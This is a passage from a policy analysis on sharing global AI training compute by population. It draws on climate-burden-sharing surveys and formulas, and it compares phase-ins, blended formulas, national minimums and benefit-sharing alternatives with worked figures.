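Under the framework, American companies that wanted general permission to build abroad also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. So the US government was willing to use national quotas that it set itself and that protected its lead.

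Harithas predicted that countries in the middle tier would resent being forbidden to try to lead in AI, even if they had no realistic chance of succeeding. Some might work together on AI systems that did not depend on the United States. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main limits took effect. The resentment Harithas described helps explain why a country might want an entitlement to compute it could not yet use. Americans would have just as much reason to resent a rule that stopped them from training AI.

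### What surveys can show

Ordinary people like equal shares much more than governments do, at least for carbon. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) analysed a 2021–2022 survey of 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries. In the high-income countries, 64% of respondents supported a worldwide carbon budget divided into tradable national shares, and most of the others were indifferent.

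The survey then asked how to divide the budget. Shares in proportion to population were the most popular choice, with at least 84% support in every country among people who expressed a view, and shares in proportion to present emissions were the least popular. But in China 96% supported shares by population and 86% supported shares by present emissions. The two would produce very different results, so many people apparently agree with whichever principle sounds reasonable when they read it.

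Support falls when people learn what a policy would cost them. In 2023 Fabre and colleagues surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain about a Global Climate Scheme that would cap emissions, auction the permits and give every adult in the world an equal payment. The survey explained that a typical person in these countries would lose money, and tested whether respondents had understood this. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) repeated the question with 12,001 people in eleven countries and added information about price rises.

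| Survey | What people judged | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, 20 countries | Emission shares by population, cost not given | 87% (question worded differently) | 84% or more in every country |
| 2023, five countries | Global Climate Scheme, cost given | 54% | 76% across four European countries |
| 2025, eleven countries | Global Climate Scheme, cost and price rises given | 49% | 55% for all eleven; 85% in Saudi Arabia |

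The first row leaves out people who were indifferent, while the other two come from yes-or-no questions, so the rows don't measure the fall in support exactly.

Fabre and colleagues checked whether people were exaggerating their support to look good. They gave some respondents a list of policies that included the scheme and others a list without it, and asked only how many they supported. The difference between the two groups implied about as much support as the direct question found. In another test, respondents could sign a petition whose results would go to their head of state's office. Support held steady in the United States and fell by seven points in Europe, to 69%.

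Support for the scheme dropped by 11 points when Americans read six arguments against it and three in favour. A real campaign over compute would have wealthy companies on one side, and opponents could point out that China would gain.

Global redistribution also matters little to most voters. When asked about their worries, people in the 2025 survey mentioned the cost of living far more often than inequality between countries. They typically underestimated support for the scheme among their fellow citizens by 16 points, which may be one reason politicians rarely propose anything like it.

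This evidence is indirect, because no published survey appears to have asked people whether they would accept equal shares of compute. Money would probably not be the main obstacle. Americans in the 2025 survey were told that the climate scheme would cost the average person $90 a month, or $1,080 a year, while the permit bill in the worked example is $102 a year. But accepting the climate scheme doesn't mean letting a military rival overtake the United States, and Fabre adjusted the scheme so that China would neither gain nor lose.

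The closest evidence on AI comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary regulations that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

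Across all seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, and it came from five of the countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Public support for international control is therefore weakest in the two countries whose consent a compute treaty would need most. American voters might well support stricter limits on AI, but a president could satisfy them with a domestic law, without giving other countries a share of compute.

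## Phased and mixed versions of the rule

The full rule would cut American training rights by 94% at once, and no American government is likely to accept that. Negotiators could soften the rule by basing only part of each country's share on population, phasing it in, or applying it only to new capacity. They could also guarantee each country a minimum, or share money or access to AI instead of training rights. The first three versions would make the gains and losses smaller or slower without changing who wins. A minimum could turn China from a winner into a loser.

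### Mixing population with present holdings

Climate researchers already have a formula for positions between grandfathering and equal shares. Raupach and Davis (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, use it to divide the carbon dioxide the world can still emit. Applied to compute, it becomes

share = w × population share + (1 − w) × present holding

where w is the weight on population, from 0 (pure grandfathering) to 1 (the full rule). With w at 0.1, the American share is 0.1 × 4.2 + 0.9 × 72 = 65.2%.

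| Weight on population (w) | United States | China | India | Sub-Saharan Africa | American chips displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 10% | 0–5% | 0–1% | none |
| 0.1 | 65% | 11% | 2–6% | 2–3% | 0.4 million |
| 0.5 | 38% | 13.5% | 9–11% | 8–8.5% | 2.0 million |
| 0.83 | 16% | 16% | 15–16% | 13% | 3.4 million |
| 1 | 4.2% | 17% | 17.8% | 16% | 4.1 million |

The figures are ranges because little is known about Indian and African holdings. The last column assumes a cap equal to present training compute and no trade in permits.

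Each country's gain or loss is the weight w times its gap under the full rule, so no choice of w turns a winner into a loser, but the ranking does change. China matches the United States at a weight of about 0.83, and India does at almost the same weight. India overtakes China only when w is between 0.86 and 0.93, so it has more reason than China to insist on a high weight.

At a weight of 0.5, the United States would have 2.8 times China's training rights, compared with about seven times now. Moving the displaced chips to inference would add about 15% to the world's inference capacity, half as much as under the full rule.

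Giving population less weight would reduce the poorest countries' income more than the training rights they could use. Even if population had a weight of only 0.1, sub-Saharan Africa could train with at least 96,000 H100-equivalents all year, more than it could soon use. But if countries could sell permits at $1 an hour, a country with no chips would receive 63 cents a person, compared with $6.33 if compute were divided by population alone.

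Raupach and Davis call a blend of grandfathering and equal shares the most viable option for carbon. Grandfathering alone would leave developing countries little room to grow, while equal shares alone would require North America to cut emissions by more than 15% a year to keep warming below 2°C, compared with 1.4% for Africa. Existing power stations and other equipment in North America, Europe and China would also emit more over their lifetimes than those regions' equal shares allow. The argument about existing equipment is weaker for compute, because most displaced chips could serve users, while a coal plant has no comparable second use. The case for blending compute shares depends more on American bargaining power.

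The argument for equal claims does not determine what w should be if it is less than 1. Even at 0.5, each American would have 14 to 18 times the training rights of each Indian. Countries could also gain training rights by buying chips before holdings are counted under the treaty. At a weight of 0.5, one extra percentage point of holdings on the day of the count would add half a percentage point of training rights for as long as the formula applied. Negotiators could prevent this by using holdings from a date before the talks began.

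### A ten-year phase-in

Contraction and convergence is a climate proposal that the Global Commons Institute, a small London organisation, developed in the 1990s. World emissions contract to a safe level, while national shares converge on equal emissions per person by an agreed date. Raupach and Davis describe their formula as a simplified version without the timetable. To put a timetable back, a compute treaty could raise w from 0 to 1 in ten equal yearly steps:

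| Year | United States | China | India | Sub-Saharan Africa | American training allowed (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 10% | 0–5% | 0–1% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 58% | 11% | 4–8% | 3–4% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 45% | 13% | 7–10% | 6–7% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 31% | 14% | 11–13% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 18% | 16% | 14–15% | 13% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 4.2% | 17% | 17.8% | 16% | 0.25 |

Almost no chips would stand idle. The schedule displaces about 0.4 million American chips a year, and moving them to inference would add only 3% a year to the world's inference capacity. Owners would have to move fewer than that because some chips would wear out anyway. If chips lasted five years and their ages were evenly spread, about 0.86 million American training chips would wear out each year. Owners could then keep to the schedule without moving any, by replacing about half of the worn-out chips for the first five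 years and about a tenth after that. But most chips are fairly new, so fewer would wear out in the early years and owners would have to move some.

China would do worse in the early years than under the full rule. After one year, its allowance would be only 7% above its present training, whereas the full rule would immediately allow 70% more. The United States would still have six times China's rights. China would have to trust later American governments to keep making cuts through at least two presidential elections, and the United States has already left the Paris Agreement twice.

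These figures include convergence but no contraction. If the cap also shrank steadily to half its original size over the ten years, China's allowance would stay near its present 0.6 million H100-equivalents for about six years and then fall to 0.51 million. China would end up training less than it does now, even with 17% of the cap. India would be allowed 0.53 million, still more than it can be using today.

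A phase-in still leads to equal shares, but countries that start above their share keep using extra compute until then. Some climate researchers add up a "carbon debt" for the years in which a country emits more than its equal share. Counted the same way, the American training debt would equal about 3.4 years of the world's capped training if w rose smoothly over the decade. Permits for that much compute would cost $178 billion at $1 an hour. American companies would also keep the models they built with the extra compute.

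### Dividing only new capacity

AI capacity is growing so fast that the American share could fall steeply without anyone switching off a chip. Suppose the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year and all the new chips go to other countries. After t years the American share is 72 ÷ 3.3^t, and it reaches 4.2% when

t = ln(72 ÷ 4.2) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 2.4 years.

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the 3.3 is 2.7 to 4.1, which gives a time of 2.0 to 2.9 years.

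Quarterly chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the whole stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the American share takes 3.1 years to fall to 4.2%.

The stock of chips doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as sales, but here the difference is small. Starting from about 50 million H100-equivalents in December 2026 and adding the projected sales quarter by quarter gives 2.9 years. At such growth rates, old chips soon become a small share of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. With 2.5-fold annual growth, they would make up 84%.

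In practice the dilution would probably take longer. American data centres still buy most new chips, and chip companies would have to turn those customers away. The rest of the world would need room for 30 million new H100-equivalents in the first year, on top of the 5.6 million it has in the illustration, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The treaty would also have to let American owners replace worn-out chips with equal computing power, or the American stock would shrink. Even with sales to the United States barred, the Gulf states, Europe and China could outbid poorer countries such as Ethiopia for nearly all the chips.

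The larger problem is that dilution requires the total to grow, which a fixed cap on training prevents. If the cap stays at 6 million H100-equivalents, the United States can reach a 4.2% share only by cutting its training compute from 4.3 million to 0.25 million. Avoiding any cut would require a cap 17 times as large, which would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to restrain AI.

A cap that grew slowly would be a compromise. Countries would keep their present training rights and divide each year's increase by population. If the cap has grown by a factor G, the result is the same as the mixed formula with

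w = 1 − 1 ÷ G.

When the cap has doubled, w is 0.5 and the American share is 38%. The next table shows how long China would take to match the United States under this arrangement, and how long the American share would take to reach 4.2% if the United States got none of the increase.

| Yearly growth of the cap | China matches the United States, increase divided by population | American share reaches 4.2%, no increase for the United States |
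|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 20% | 9.7 years | 15.6 years |
| None | never | never |

With growth of 20% a year, China would catch up about a year and a half later than under the ten-year phase-in, and no country would have to reduce its training. Equal shares would apply only to added compute, not to what countries already had. This version would not help anyone who wanted less training than today.

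### A minimum for every country

A treaty could also guarantee each country a small amount of training and leave the rest of the cap where it is. One possible minimum is a yearly run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the 193 members of the United Nations, this would take

193 × 3 × 10^24 ÷ (7.5 × 10^28) ≈ 0.8% of the cap.

Allowing ten times as much, so that countries could also run experiments, would take about 8%. The full rule would reallocate at least 68%.

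Using the smaller minimum would take about 240 H100s running all year, which would cost around $4 million to rent at $2 an hour each. Renting that many for each of the more than 45 governments of sub-Saharan Africa would cost roughly $200 million a year. If these governments pooled their allowances, they could do one run of about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over a quarter the size of Grok 4's. The treaty would have to count training on rented foreign chips against the renter's allowance, not the host's.

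A flat minimum gives every country the same amount regardless of population, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, would get as much as Nigeria, with 240 million. The treaty could instead guarantee every country a tenth of its population share, which would give Nigeria 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year but leave Tuvalu with too little to train a useful model.

This second minimum would take at most 7.9% of the cap, because countries outside the United States and China have 78.8% of the world's people. If every country above the minimum gave up the same fraction of its training, the American share would fall to no less than 66% and China's to no less than 9.2%. China would lose slightly, as would the EU, which probably already holds several times its minimum. Countries with almost no compute would gain. The survey *LLM Harms* (2025) says that all of Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI compute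 and that researchers there depend on sporadic grants of computing credits.

A minimum for each country would barely change the balance between the United States and China, and it would leave hardly any American chips idle. It replaces the original claim to an equal share for each person with a much more modest claim to enough for each country. Still, a minimum that came with chips might do more for Ethiopia than an equal share without them. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 for enforceable guarantees of durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. Such a guarantee would address the supply problem that a training allowance leaves unsolved.

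### Sharing money or access instead

Countries could leave training where it is and share what it produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

**Sharing money** instead of permits could give people the same income without a cap. At $1 an hour, all the permits in the worked example are worth about $53 billion a year. A levy of just over 5% on the roughly $1 trillion that companies invest in AI each year would raise the same amount. Divided by population, it would pay each person $6.33 a year, and sub-Saharan Africa would receive $8.4 billion in total. Companies would build somewhat less, but they would not have to leave chips idle.

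The difficulty is who collects the tax. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, points out that countries with advanced chips can set the tax rate on them, while countries that rent those chips cannot. It calls for taxes on usage that benefit both groups. Without an agreement on such taxes, poorer countries would depend on the American government to share its revenue every year.

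**Access** would cost even less. If owners set aside 1% of the world's inference capacity and divided it by population, the set-aside would be worth about $2.5 billion a year at $2 per H100-hour. Sub-Saharan Africa would receive about 196 million H100-hours a year, 78 times what Gitau said the whole continent needs now. But only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues, so many of the poorest would benefit more from cash or an internet connection.

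American officials might favour this version, since the Trump administration has wanted to spread American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence. For the countries receiving it, American influence is also the main drawback. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones, and a government that relied on American models would have little protection if the United States cut it off. Dennis and colleagues also suggest making access conditional on safety rules, as "Atoms for Peace" did with civilian nuclear technology, but this would rely on the same power to withdraw access that makes political threats possible.

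Sharing resources gives recipients more independence, but it can also spread dangerous abilities. Some models of competition that Dennis and colleagues cite suggest that giving technology to a country that is behind could draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Promising it money instead could keep it out of the race, if it trusted the promise and valued a share of the proceeds more than a risky attempt to catch up. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with a third aim, preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The population rule conflicts with that aim because it would entitle 26 states to train a model the size of Grok 4.

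Shared data centres are a middle option between giving countries their own chips and giving them access to someone else's models. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing facilities with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, and development-bank money to help pay for using them. The G20 could host such a scheme, since its members include the United States, China, India and the African Union.

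In *Compute as Power*, Connerly (2026) reports from a meeting at Duke University that a multinational pool would need rules for membership, contributions, allocation and disputes, and that without them the largest contributors might dictate who gets what. Voting by population would prevent that, since India and sub-Saharan Africa would together have 34% of the votes and the United States 4.2%. The pool would then follow the principle of equal shares, even though most of the world's training would stay outside it, but the United States would have little reason to contribute many chips.
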